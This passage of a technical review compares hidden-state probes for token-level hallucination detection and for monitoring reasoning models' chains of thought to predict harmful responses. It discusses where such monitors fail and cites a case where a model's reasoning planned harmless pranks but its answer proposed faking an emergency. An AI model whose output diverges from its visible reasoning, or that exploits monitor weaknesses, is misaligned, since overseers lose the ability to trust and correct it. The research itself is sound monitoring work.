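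Even for a short text with one label, a probe that reads a single token works only if the model's state at that token encodes the information needed for the label. McKenzie and colleagues' last-token probes were consistently poor at recognising high-stakes conversations. Tillman and Mossing, however, found that reading the last state worked substantially better than scaling all the states to the same length and averaging them. The two studies used different tasks, models and training data, so it is not yet clear which difference reversed the ranking. Comparing several positions on validation data takes little extra work, because one run of the model produces the states at all of them.

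## Hallucinated spans in long answers

A twenty-sentence biography may contain only one invented detail, such as the name of a prize, and the reader needs to know which claim is false.

### One label for twenty sentences

A classifier that compresses a biography into one vector returns one score for the whole text. A biography whose third sentence is false should get the same score as one whose seventeenth is false, so even a perfect classifier of this kind can't locate the error. *HalluEntity*, a dataset that labels individual names, dates and similar items in generated biographies, makes the same criticism of detectors that score whole sentences or paragraphs.

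A response-level label is also a weak training target. Suppose each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that an answer contains an error is then 23% for 5 sentences, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60, so a probe could predict the label fairly well from length alone. In the 20-sentence answers that contain an error, about 92% of the sentences are correct, but training a mean probe moves its weights towards the states of those sentences too.

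One remedy is to label every token and have the probe classify each one separately. The other is to link neighbouring predictions, so that a token's score also depends on evidence from the tokens around it. A study that adopts both at once can't show which one helped.

### The first token of a hallucinated span

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examines how the evidence of hallucination changes within a hallucinated span. Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on source texts, in which annotators marked the passages that the source contradicts or doesn't support. For answers from four open models, they recomputed the probabilities that each model had given to every possible next token. They then grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the span and compared each group with the correct tokens.

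The clearest signal was entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. For the first token of a span, entropy and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the chosen token was) reached AUROCs close to 80% in all four models. For later tokens, every signal was only slightly better than chance. This is probably because many first names are plausible when a model starts to invent a person's name, but after "Jon" the next token may be almost certain.

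The first-token result varied greatly from answer to answer. It also depends on where annotators start a span, and CH-Wang and colleagues found that their annotators often disagreed about exact boundaries. Snel and Oh tested only signals from the output probabilities, so the contrast could differ for hidden states.

A test that pools all hallucinated tokens can make a detector look almost useless even if it is good at finding where errors begin. For example, if its AUROC is 80% on the first token of a six-token span and 52% on each of the others, its AUROC over all six is the average, 57%.

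Hallucinated words also tend to occur in runs. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, counted transitions between words in RAGTruth. The next word was hallucinated 90.2% of the time after a hallucinated word, but only 0.6% of the time after a correct one. If each label depends only on the previous one, with these probabilities, a word five places after a known hallucination has a 60% chance of being hallucinated, and one ten places after it has a 37% chance, compared with 6% for a random word. A model with a memory can carry the strong evidence at the first hallucinated token forward to later tokens that provide little evidence themselves.

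### A ten-token example

Suppose a chatbot writes "She studied law at St Anne's College in Oxford", and only the college is wrong. The scores below are invented log-odds, where a positive score means the token is more likely hallucinated than not. An independent detector flags every token with a score above zero.

| Token | Score | Independent decision | Best total if correct | Best total if hallucinated | Tagging model |
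|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | −3 | | 0 | −3 | |
| studied | −2 | | 0 | −3 | |
| law | 0.5 | flagged | 0 | −0.5 | |
| at | −3 | | 0 | −3.5 | |
| St | 3 | flagged | 0 | 2 | flagged |
| Anne | −0.5 | | 1 | 1.5 | flagged |
| 's | −1 | | 1 | 0.5 | flagged |
| College | 2 | flagged | 1 | 2.5 | flagged |
| in | −2 | | 1.5 | 0.5 | |
| Oxford | −2 | | 1.5 | −1.5 | |

The independent detector wrongly flags "law" and splits the college's name in two. The tagging model instead chooses all ten labels together to maximize the sum of the flagged tokens' scores, minus a transition penalty of 1 for each change of label. Flagging "law", "St" and "College" separately gives $0.5+3+2-6=-0.5$, while flagging the whole name gives $3-0.5-1+2-2=1.5$, the highest total of any labelling.

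The model doesn't have to try all 1,024 labellings. With $u_t$ as the score of token $t$, it keeps the best total so far that ends in "correct", $F_t$, and the best that ends in "hallucinated", $H_t$:

$$F_t=\max(F_{t-1},\,H_{t-1}-1),\qquad H_t=u_t+\max(H_{t-1},\,F_{t-1}-1).$$

This procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, starts with $F_1=0$ and $H_1=u_1$. At the end, it takes the larger total and traces its choices back to the start. A conditional random field (CRF) works the same way but learns a separate penalty for each pair of neighbouring labels.

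The transition penalty can also cause real errors to be missed. A wrong token surrounded by clearly correct ones is flagged only if its score is above 2, because flagging it alone changes the label twice. In RAGTruth, 10.5% of hallucinated spans are one word long.

### Independent decisions on hidden states

In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes to detect hallucinations, using spans labeled by people in three tasks where the prompt contains the facts: news summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions. Three annotators marked the smallest passages that would have to change to correct the answer, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it. One probe scored each hidden state of Llama-2-13B separately. The other applied attention pooling to all hidden states of the answer up to the current token.

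Their measure gives partial credit for overlapping spans. Recall is the average share of each annotated span that the probe flags, and precision is the average share of each flagged span that lies inside an annotated one. The table gives the resulting F1, in per cent, for the best single layer.

| Task | Tuned random guessing | Linear probe | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 31 | 52 | 54 |
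| Dialogue | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 13 | 54 | 54 |

Access to earlier states therefore added at most two points. The attention weights contain no position term, so this gain can't come from the order of those states. A linear probe that combined all the layers gained about as much without using any earlier tokens. The hidden state of the current token already contains context, so a separate memory probably has less to add.

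Obeso and colleagues applied independent decisions to much longer text. They asked models for detailed answers about people, research topics and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had access to web search, then marked entities such as names, dates and citations, and labelled each one as supported or not. A linear probe scored every token, and an entity's score was the highest score among its tokens.

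A false entity can include correct tokens, as in "born in 2002", so labelling all of them as hallucinated would mislead the probe. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \ell\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the log loss, $i$ runs over all tokens and $s$ over the entities. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. At first every token in a false entity has to score high, and by the end one is enough. The second term links the tokens of an entity during training, but it ignores their order.

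On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 87%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Semantic entropy does not use the entity labels, so this gap reflects supervised training as well as the choice of signal. The AUROC rose to 90% when Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the language model. The adapters change the hidden states, so the three extra points come from fine-tuning the model, not from reading the states in order.

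Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia answers, but probes trained only on short answers did worse on long ones. Obeso and colleagues trained the probes for their main results on both.

The annotation supplies the entity boundaries in this test, so the 87% measures how well the probe ranks marked entities, which is easier than finding false passages in unmarked text. The labels are also imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their annotator found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

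With labels this noisy, even a detector that identified every false entity correctly could not reach 87%. Its AUROC would be the average of the share of "hallucinated" labels that are correct and the share of "supported" labels that are correct. At the measured error rates, this average is at most 82.5%, whatever proportion of the entities is false. So either the labels are more accurate on real answers than on the test passages, or the probe also predicts some of the annotator's mistakes. The second explanation is plausible for real but obscure entities, because Obeso and colleagues counted "insufficient information" as hallucinated.

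### Neural differential equations

*HD-NDEs* (2025) models the whole sequence of states, but with only one label per statement. It starts from the last layer's states and reduces each to 1,024 numbers, giving $y_0,\dots,y_n$. A small network $h$ produces a starting value $z(0)$, and a second network $f$ determines how fast $z$ changes:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(t,z).$$

This is a neural ordinary differential equation. A program can solve it in small steps. Euler's method with a step size of 1 gives $z_{t+1}=z_t+f(t,z_t)$. *HD-NDEs* uses a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates $f$ four times per step and averages the results to reduce the error. A linear layer and a sigmoid then turn the path of $z$ into a probability. Training computes the gradient by solving another differential equation backwards.

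After the start, this equation receives no further input. The controlled version takes in the changes between token states. In Euler form,

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+f(t,z_t)\,(y_{t+1}-y_t),$$

where $f$ now returns a matrix. Suppose $z$ starts at 1, a rise in the first coordinate of $y$ doubles it, and a rise in the second adds 1. If the first coordinate rises before the second, $z$ goes from 1 to 2 to 3. In the opposite order, it goes from 1 to 2 to 4. The controlled version can therefore use order. In this stepwise form it is a recurrent network, so an ordinary recurrent network would be the obvious baseline. A third version, the stochastic one, adds random noise to the first equation at each step. All three differ from the Koopman approach in that their update rules are nonlinear.

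The main test used about 2,100 statements on companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions. GPT-4o had made true statements false by slightly changing their wording. The averages below cover four topics and six language models.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neural network on the last token | 62% |
| Linear probe on a key token | 63% |
| Ordinary differential equation | 70% |
| Controlled differential equation | 76% |
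| Stochastic differential equation | 76% |

The 14-point gain doesn't show that order helps, because both baselines read a single token and *HD-NDEs* reports no mean-pooled probe on the same states. The paper's example of a reversed statement is "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". If many false statements contain added negations, a probe that only detects the word "doesn't" could also outperform the baselines.

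Comparing the three equations gives no better evidence that order matters. Only the controlled version takes in the text step by step, but the stochastic version does equally well. As written, the ordinary and stochastic versions depend on the text only through $z(0)$. That value must depend on more than the first token, because a true statement and its reversal can begin with the same words, but the paper doesn't explain how $h$ combines the tokens.

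On four question-answering datasets, the last-token and key-token methods came within six points of the differential-equation methods. The researchers had picked right and wrong answers for these datasets whose wording differed as much as possible, so a single state may be enough. But the differential-equation methods kept their lead on a new topic. With Vicuna-13B, they scored 80% to 84% on inventions after training on the other three topics, while the single-token methods scored 65% to 69%.

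*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) also used one label per answer. Transformer probes, including one with position information, outperformed a network that took the average hidden state as input. But that average covered all 32 layers as well as all tokens, so the transformers may have benefited from choosing better layers.

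### A recurrent model with a shuffled control

Itkin's study has the most informative control for order. Its classifiers are trained and tested on word-level labels from RAGTruth, where about 5.6% of the words are hallucinated. Each word has 33 features, which can be computed without access to the model that generated the answer. They include overlap with the source text, the word's improbability under a small language model, and whether a third model classifies the sentence as implied by the source. The main classifier is a bidirectional gated recurrent unit (BiGRU), which runs one recurrent network from each end of the answer and combines their hidden states at every word.

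| Classifier | What it adds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | | 73.0% |
| Feed-forward network on single words | Size and nonlinearity | 76.5% |
| BiGRU on shuffled words | Information from the rest of the answer | 79.1% |
| BiGRU | Word order | 84.0% |

The feed-forward network is about as large as the BiGRU, so size alone explains only 3.5 of the 11 points. Itkin attributes the last 4.9 points to order. These figures come from ten training runs per model, with a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points for the BiGRU.

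The shuffled model is an imperfect control. Two of the 33 features give the word's original position and move with it when the words are shuffled, so the network could in principle reconstruct the order. A recurrent network also has to learn to ignore a random order, as in Zaheer and colleagues' digit experiment, so a network that ignores order by design might score above 79.1%. That would leave less than 4.9 points attributable to order. All the models also receive running averages and differences between neighbouring words, so even the logistic regression uses some information about word order.

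Most of the benefit seems to come from nearby words. A convolutional network that reads only those words reached 81.3%, three quarters of the way from logistic regression's score to the BiGRU's. Itkin also calculates that knowing the previous word's true label removes 76% of the uncertainty about the current word's label. But a detector has only the neighbouring words' features, not their true labels, so this figure measures how regular the labels are rather than how much a detector can gain.

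The BiGRU is better at marking the rest of a span than at finding its start. It located the start of 29.8% of the spans to within three words, with a precision of 17.1%. Logistic regression located 51.7%, with a precision of 10.0%. The BiGRU's advantage also shrank on other data. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on PsiloQA, a question-answering dataset in which 53% of the tokens are hallucinated, it scored 63.4% and logistic regression scored 61.8%. When trained on PsiloQA and tested on RAGTruth, it led by five points.

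Itkin also tried the features of an earlier detector, Lookback Lens, which measures how much each token attends to the source text relative to the answer so far. With attention maps from Qwen3-14B, logistic regression reached 73% and the BiGRU 83.8%. The features and labels were the same for both models, so they can't explain the gain. But the BiGRU is also larger, uses information from the whole answer and takes order into account, and Itkin reports no shuffled model for these features to separate those effects.

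A third experiment used the hidden states of the models that had written the answers. For two models, a linear probe reached only 54% and 57%, and a BiGRU reached 64% and 63%. Itkin concludes that the states don't reliably encode hallucination, which is hard to reconcile with the results of CH-Wang and colleagues and of Obeso and colleagues. The tasks and labels differ, however, and overfitting could explain the poor result, because this probe had 16,384 inputs per word and was trained on answers from a single model. The BiGRU's gain of 6 to 9 points suggests that reading the states as a sequence can help when individual states are weak predictors.

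### Tagging where an error begins

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, labeled each token as outside a hallucination, at the beginning of one or inside one. Marking the beginning separates adjacent errors and makes some label sequences invalid, such as "inside" directly after "outside". The scheme also rules out comparisons with coarser detectors. Gupta and Buscaldi note that probes like those of *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* give one score per claim, which can't be converted into token labels.

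The table shows how well several classifiers trained on hidden states found the first tokens of errors in answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, one token at a time | 32% | 39% | 35% |
| Bidirectional recurrent network | 29% | 40% | 33% |
| The same with a CRF | 42% | 24% | 31% |
| The same with attention and a CRF | 42% | 30% | 35% |

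The CRF raised precision but lowered recall. Given the 265 true first tokens in the test set, these figures imply that it cut the number of flagged beginnings from about 370 to 150. Raising the threshold could have a similar effect, so the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, is a fairer comparison. In a second run with randomly chosen layers, linking decisions made the ranking worse, as this area was 38% for the feed-forward network, 31% for the recurrent one and 25% with the CRF. Random guessing would give 2.4%.

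The way the CRF's scores were computed may account for part of that drop. In Itkin's experiments, reading a CRF's raw scores as probabilities gave an AUROC of 66.6%. Summing over all possible label sequences, as the model's definition requires, raised it to 84.5%, the same as for a BiGRU without a CRF. Gupta and Buscaldi don't specify which method they used. Their recurrent models also received only 64 numbers per token, compressed by a network trained to classify tokens one at a time, which may have discarded information about neighbouring tokens.

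Replacing the model that supplied the hidden states had a larger effect. When Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) processed SmolLM2's answers, the feed-forward network's F1 for first tokens rose from 35% to 48%. All these results come from a single training run. The test set of answers by Mistral-7B, a larger model, had only 57 first tokens, too few to rank the classifiers reliably.

### Words that come later

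Part of the recurrent models' gain comes from using text after the token they classify. In the ten-token example, the tagging model flags the whole college name only because "College" has a high score. If it had to label the tokens after reading only as far as "'s", the highest-scoring choice would be to flag "St" alone, for a total of 1, and label "Anne" and "'s" as correct.

In Itkin's comparison, a forward-only network reached 80.2%, a backward-only network 81.7%, and a bidirectional network 84.0%. A bidirectional model can check a finished answer, but it can't score a token before the rest of the answer is written. Itkin's forward network, as tested, couldn't do so either, because one of its features is the word's position divided by the length of the finished answer, and others require the complete sentence.

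The probes of CH-Wang and colleagues and of Obeso and colleagues don't have this restriction, because they read only the current token's state or earlier ones. A tagging model could also wait for a few more words before deciding. Itkin's result for nearby words suggests that a short delay might preserve much of the gain, but the study doesn't test a delayed detector.

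## Trajectories of probe scores

Recurrent detectors carry a whole vector from one token to the next. It takes much less computation to keep only a probe's score at each token and describe how the score rises and falls over the text. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on seven reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter Llama, four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two Gemma-4 models with 12 and 31 billion.

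Their probes receive only the prompt and the chain of thought, and predict whether the final response will be harmful. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labelled the responses. The reasoning text is an imperfect guide to the response, because the two had different labels in 3% to 12% of cases. In one example, the smallest Qwen3 model's reasoning included a plan to suggest only harmless prank calls, but its response proposed faking an emergency. Language models that judged the reasoning text reached AUROCs between 66.0% and 87.8%.

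### A probe at every token

At each of 12 or 14 layers, a small network $\phi$ transforms the state of every token. The probe keeps the highest value so far in each coordinate and scores the result:

$$u_t = \max_{i\le t}\phi(h_i), \qquad s_t = w^\top u_t + b.$$

A final layer weights the scores from the different layers and turns them into a probability $p_t$. The trajectory is the series $p_1,\dots,p_T$ over the prompt and reasoning. Its last value, $p_T$, is the score an ordinary maximum-pooling probe would give the whole text, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues use it as the static baseline.

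The running maxima never fall, but the score can, because $w$ has negative entries. Suppose $\phi$ maps two tokens to (2, 0) and (0, 3), with $w=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$. The running maxima are (2, 0) and then (2, 3), so the scores are 2 and −1. With the tokens in the opposite order, the scores are −3 and −1, so token order affects the intermediate scores but not the final one.

### Pooling and training data

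Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their probes on four kinds of data. For the first three, they took texts and labels from existing datasets and either put the prompt and response into a template with a notice about possibly harmful content, put only the response into the template, or ran the messages through the model in its usual chat format. For the fourth, they had each model write its own reasoning and response, and used that response's label. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models on the WildGuardMix test set, calculated from the published results.

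| Training data | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with prompt and response | 70.5% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Template with response only | 53.3% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Messages in chat format | 78.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| The model's own reasoning | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| All four | 72.0% | 91.3% | 92.5% |

The last-token probe did worse than both pooled probes in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its score also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so its value at any one token means little. Single token positions had been much more useful on short factual answers.

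Mean pooling outperforms the last-token probe by 31 points when the probes train on templated responses, but by only 10 when they train on the model's own reasoning. The last-token probe's performance therefore drops more when the training text differs from the test text.

The difference between mean and maximum pooling is small, and the probes differ in more than their pooling rule. The maximum-pooling probe is a neural network with 46 to 86 million parameters, while the mean and last-token probes fit a normal distribution to each class at every layer and combine the resulting scores.

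In an earlier version of the paper, mean pooling performed near chance because of a rounding error. The mean probe subtracts one class score from another. Both scores are in the thousands and they differ by about 1, but the 16-bit format that Chrabąszcz and colleagues had used can only represent numbers of that size in steps of 8 to 16. With 32-bit numbers, the same kind of probe reached more than 90%.

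### A second classifier

To use the whole trajectory, Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarise it in 55 numbers, which they sort into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Overall level | Mean, maximum, variance, last value, slope |
| Shape and trend | Curvature, largest fall from a peak, variance of the changes between tokens |
| Thirds of the text | Mean of each third, differences between thirds |
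| Boundary | Jump from the last prompt token to the first reasoning token |
| Sustained signals | Number of peaks, longest run above 0.7, how often the score crosses its own mean |
| Landmarks | Position of the highest value, ratio of the reasoning's mean to the prompt's |

A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then predicts the label from these numbers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the forest with the same probe's static score in 112 settings, which combined four training datasets, four test sets and seven models.

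| Static AUROC | Settings | Average gain | Settings that improved | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | +21.7 points | 34 | 0 |
| 70% to 80% | 29 | +6.8 points | 27 | 0 |
| 80% or more | 49 | 0.0 points | 28 | 14 |

The average gain over all the settings is about 8 points. The evidence for a gain is weak on the cases that motivated the study, which are harmful responses that follow harmless-looking reasoning. In a test on 508 of these harmful responses, with thresholds that flag 5% of safe responses, the static probe detected 38.4% and the trajectory classifier detected 42.1%. This difference could be due to chance.

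The choice of features seems to matter little. A one-dimensional convolutional network that took the trajectory itself as input, stretched or shrunk to 512 steps, did about as well as the forest. On four of the models, with WildGuardMix for training and a different dataset, Aegis, for testing, the network averaged 81.3%, the forest 82.3%, and the static score 78.5%. A one-point difference over four models is weak support for Chrabąszcz and colleagues' conclusion that their features are more accurate than learned ones. We also can't tell from this comparison whether order helps, because the network and the forest can both use it.

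### Mathematical errors

Chrabąszcz and colleagues repeated the experiment on mathematics, where the probe predicts whether the final answer will be wrong. They trained the probe on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with marked errors. The static score ranged from 66% to 76% on competition problems from the MATH dataset, and from 31% to 76% on the school-level word problems of GSM8K.

When the researchers trained the forest on six of MATH's seven problem categories and tested it on the seventh, it beat the static score by 6.3 points on average, and in 38 of the 49 combinations of model and category. Much of this came from the two Gemma models, which gained 16.4 and 13.7 points. The other five models gained 2.8 points on average, though one of them, the Llama model, lost 3.4. Only 8 of the 49 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and 7 of those came from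 the smaller Gemma. Models that are good at mathematics make few errors, as few as six in some categories, which leaves little to measure.

Transfer between GSM8K and MATH mostly failed. For the Llama and Qwen3 models, a forest trained on trajectories from one dataset and tested on the other gave no gain over the static score, and on GSM8K it did substantially worse. The Gemma models, which had the weakest static scores on GSM8K, gained 24.3 and 56.6 points there. In an earlier draft, Chrabąszcz and colleagues had cross-validated the forest on the test dataset and reported the best of three classifiers in each case. They note that these two choices together had reversed the ranking, making trajectories look better than the static score.

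### Scores with the wrong sign

The gains are largest where the static probe ranks outputs in the wrong order. The table gives AUROCs on Aegis for probes trained on WildGuardMix. The third column gives the static probe's AUROC after reversing the sign of its score where that raises the AUROC.

| Model | Static | Static, better sign | Forest trained on WildGuardMix | Forest trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
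| Llama 8B | 73.4% | 73.4% | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.9% | 78.9% | 80.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.6% | 72.6% | 81.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 30.7% | 69.3% | 80.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 46.2% | 53.8% | 83.5% | 90.7% |

Flagging low scores instead of high ones turns an AUROC of 30.7% into 69.3%. For the smaller Gemma, this reduces the gain of the forest trained on WildGuardMix from 49 points to 11. The average gain over the seven models falls from 15.7 points to 9.1. On GSM8K, a gain of 56.6 points is possible only if the static AUROC was at most 43.4%, so flagging low scores would remove at least 13 points of that gain too.

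Reversing the score requires labelled examples from the new dataset to show that its sign is wrong. The forest trained on Aegis had such examples and could have learned the reversal. The forest trained on WildGuardMix had no labelled examples from Aegis, and it can't have learned a simple reversal from WildGuardMix, because the smaller Gemma's static score already has the right sign there, with an AUROC of 86.2% on the test set. That forest still reached 80.2% on Aegis. The trajectory must therefore contain something that transfers better than its last value, although this could be as simple as the average score over the prompt.

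### A correlation produced by subtraction

Chrabąszcz and colleagues stress that trajectories help most where the static probe is weakest. In mathematics, the correlation between gain and static AUROC over the seven models is −0.93 on GSM8K and −0.89 on MATH. But the gain is the trajectory AUROC $R$ minus the static AUROC $S$, so a low $S$ raises it automatically. If $R$ and $S$ are unrelated and vary equally, with variance $v$, then

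$$\mathrm{corr}(R-S,\,S)=\frac{-v}{\sqrt{2v}\,\sqrt{v}}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.71.$$

The correlation gets closer to −1 if $R$ varies less than $S$. On Aegis, the AUROCs of the forest trained on WildGuardMix range from 78.6% to 86.3%, while the static AUROCs range from 30.7% to 87.5%. The correlation between gain and static AUROC there is −0.99, although the correlation between the two AUROCs is 0.25.

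Grouping the settings by static AUROC has the same effect. A classifier that scored 80% everywhere would beat the static score by more than 10 points in every setting where that score is below 70%, and would do worse wherever it is above 80%. The results do show that the forest often stays near 80% where the static score fails. Correlating the gain with the average of the two AUROCs, or with a static AUROC measured on separate test examples, would largely avoid the artefact.

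### More labels and closer labels

The forest's training data also included information that the static probe's did not. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the probe on texts in a template, with labels that describe those texts. They then trained the forest on about 86,000 trajectories from WildGuardMix, labelled by what each model went on to write, which is what both classifiers have to predict.

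The published results allow a rough test of how much these labels matter. On the WildGuardMix test set, the static probe trained on templates averages about 92% over the seven models, and adding the forest raises this to 96.4%. Training the static probe on the model's own reasoning and behaviour, without trajectory features, gives 96.0%. So these labels alone produce nearly the whole gain on familiar data. The same comparison on Aegis would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include it.

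The size of the second training set also matters. For the five models whose static score on Aegis has the right sign, that score averages 76.9%. The forest reaches 78.0% with 1,700 training trajectories and 81.6% with all of them. Training it on Aegis instead of WildGuardMix, with the same features, raises the seven-model average from 81.6% to 89.7%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues present this as an easy way to adapt a monitor to a new domain, and it may well be. However, a fair test of the trajectory would also train a classifier on the same Aegis labels using only the final score.

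### Evidence that order matters

The paper's strongest argument that the order of scores matters comes from mathematics. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that produced it, to find the ten most influential features for detecting mathematical errors and the ten for detecting harmful responses. The two lists share no features. For mathematical errors, the leading features include how often the score crosses its own mean and how much its rate of change varies, both of which depend on order. For harmful responses, they include the last value and its ratio to the maximum. The last value is the static score itself, so the forest partly reuses that score with new training.

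SHAP values describe which features a particular forest uses, but not whether those features are necessary. If the variance of the scores and the variance of their rate of change are closely related, the forest can rely on either. Removing whole groups of features doesn't show which ones are necessary, because the first group contains both order-blind features, such as the mean, and order-dependent ones, such as the slope.

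Another result suggests, less directly, that order matters. Chrabąszcz and colleagues replaced their features with catch22, a public set of 22 general measures for time series. It came within 0.7 points of the original features on WildGuardMix and did better on Aegis for five of the seven models. catch22 normally rescales every series to mean 0 and variance 1 first. If the researchers kept this step, the overall level of the scores can't explain catch22's success. Order is then a more likely explanation, since most of the measures describe how a series changes over time.

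*STEP* (2026) avoids the problem of extra training. It applies to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. After each step of a finished chain of thought, a forward pass gives the probability of every candidate answer, and a fixed formula combines these probabilities into an estimate of whether the final answer is right. Of the three formulas tested, the one that gives later steps more weight had the highest AUROC. This gain can't come from extra labels, but weighting steps by position is enough to produce it, without modeling how one step leads to the next.

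### Length and difficulty

A trajectory also reflects the length of the text. Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors. Chrabąszcz and colleagues removed the number of tokens from their features, but their other features can still reflect length.

Running maxima make this worse. If a coordinate's values were independent draws, the $t$-th token would set a new maximum with probability $1/t$, so the expected number of new maxima in $n$ tokens is

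$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\approx\ln n+0.58.$$

The middle half of the mathematics traces are between 415 and 2,572 tokens long. The formula gives about 6.6 new maxima for the shorter length and 8.4 for the longer, so the rate per token falls almost fivefold. Features such as the variance of the changes between tokens would then fall as traces get longer, even if the reasoning were equally steady throughout.

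An experiment with shortened traces is consistent with such a leak. The table gives the forest's average AUROC over the seven models.

| Reasoning available to the classifier | Harmful responses | Mathematical errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 tokens | 88.8% | 77.7% |
| First 5% | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| First 4,000 tokens | 94.4% | 83.1% |
| Everything | 94.4% | 84.2% |

For a mathematics trace of median length, 5% is only 40 tokens, yet the 5% cut gives an AUROC eight points higher than the 50-token cut. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in the long traces, where the 5% cut keeps more tokens. But a 5% cut also reveals the total length, since 129 tokens must come from a trace of about 2,600. A 50-token cut doesn't, except for the few traces shorter than 50 tokens. Chrabąszcz and colleagues point out that the static score also gets worse under the 50-token cut, but that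 doesn't rule out a length leak, because maxima also rise with length.

In the mathematics column, the first 5% of the reasoning predicts errors slightly better than the complete trace, so the average gives no sign that later rises and falls in the trajectory help. The classifier may mostly be detecting which problems are hard for the model, which probes can do from the prompt alone. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) supports this interpretation. It trained linear probes on states from about 15% of the way through the reasoning, and compared their accuracy across questions with their accuracy on different attempts at the same question. Testing across questions consistently overestimated how well the probes judged an individual attempt.

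In other studies, length and difficulty don't explain everything. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, predicted whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer GSM8K problems correctly. The number of reasoning steps alone gave an AUROC of 65%, against 85% for features of the hidden states. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, subtracted the part of each trajectory statistic that length predicts. The remainder still varied with problem difficulty in programming and, to a lesser extent, in mathematics and logic. However, that study tests whether trajectories reflect difficulty, and a detector of wrong answers has to do more than recognise hard problems.

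### Comparing a path with its last point

The static baseline should be as strong as the classifier it is compared with. Sun and colleagues come closest to this because they trained the same kind of logistic regression on both inputs. They required the model to number its steps, and recorded its state just before each step and just before the final answer. The state moved about equally far between the first two steps in right and wrong solutions, but between the last step and the answer it moved a distance of 102 in wrong solutions and 115 in right ones.

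A classifier that received the state before the answer and the change over the last step averaged 83% across layers. The state before the answer gave 81% by itself, so the change added about two points. Features from the first steps reached only 61% to 63%.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues could make a similar comparison by training a second random forest on the final score alone, with the same 86,000 trajectories and labels. Ordinary recalibration never changes an AUROC, because it stretches or compresses the scores without reordering them. A forest can change it because it can also reverse the score or learn that intermediate values are the most dangerous. Adding the score at the end of the prompt as a second input would show how much of the gain can be achieved with only two points of the trajectory.

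The networks being compared also have to be trained equally thoroughly. Itkin's recurrent detector, which lost 4.9 points when its words were shuffled, at first led a transformer by about two points. When every network was trained until it stopped improving, seven kinds of sequence model scored between 84.3% and 84.5%. Insufficient training alone had produced a gap as large as the one Sun and colleagues found between the path and its last point.

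### Order-blind networks and shuffled sequences

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, compared a network that ignores order with a recurrent one on the same vectors. They classified candidate answers from benchmarks, not outputs the model had written. For every token, they computed the change each layer made to the hidden state, and arranged these changes in one sequence, with all the layers of the first token before those of the second.

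On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the order-blind network scored 89.9% and the recurrent one 89.1% when the training questions came from the same dataset. On unfamiliar datasets, the order-blind network scored 72.8% and the recurrent one 76.3%. This suggests that order can help a classifier generalise, but the sequence runs through layers as well as tokens. An order-blind network has no direct information about which layer a change came from, so the 3.5-point gap could reflect the order of the layers rather than the order of the words. Damirchi and colleagues also tried fixed measures of speed, acceleration and curvature, but none consistently matched the language model's own accuracy when it chose the most probable answer.

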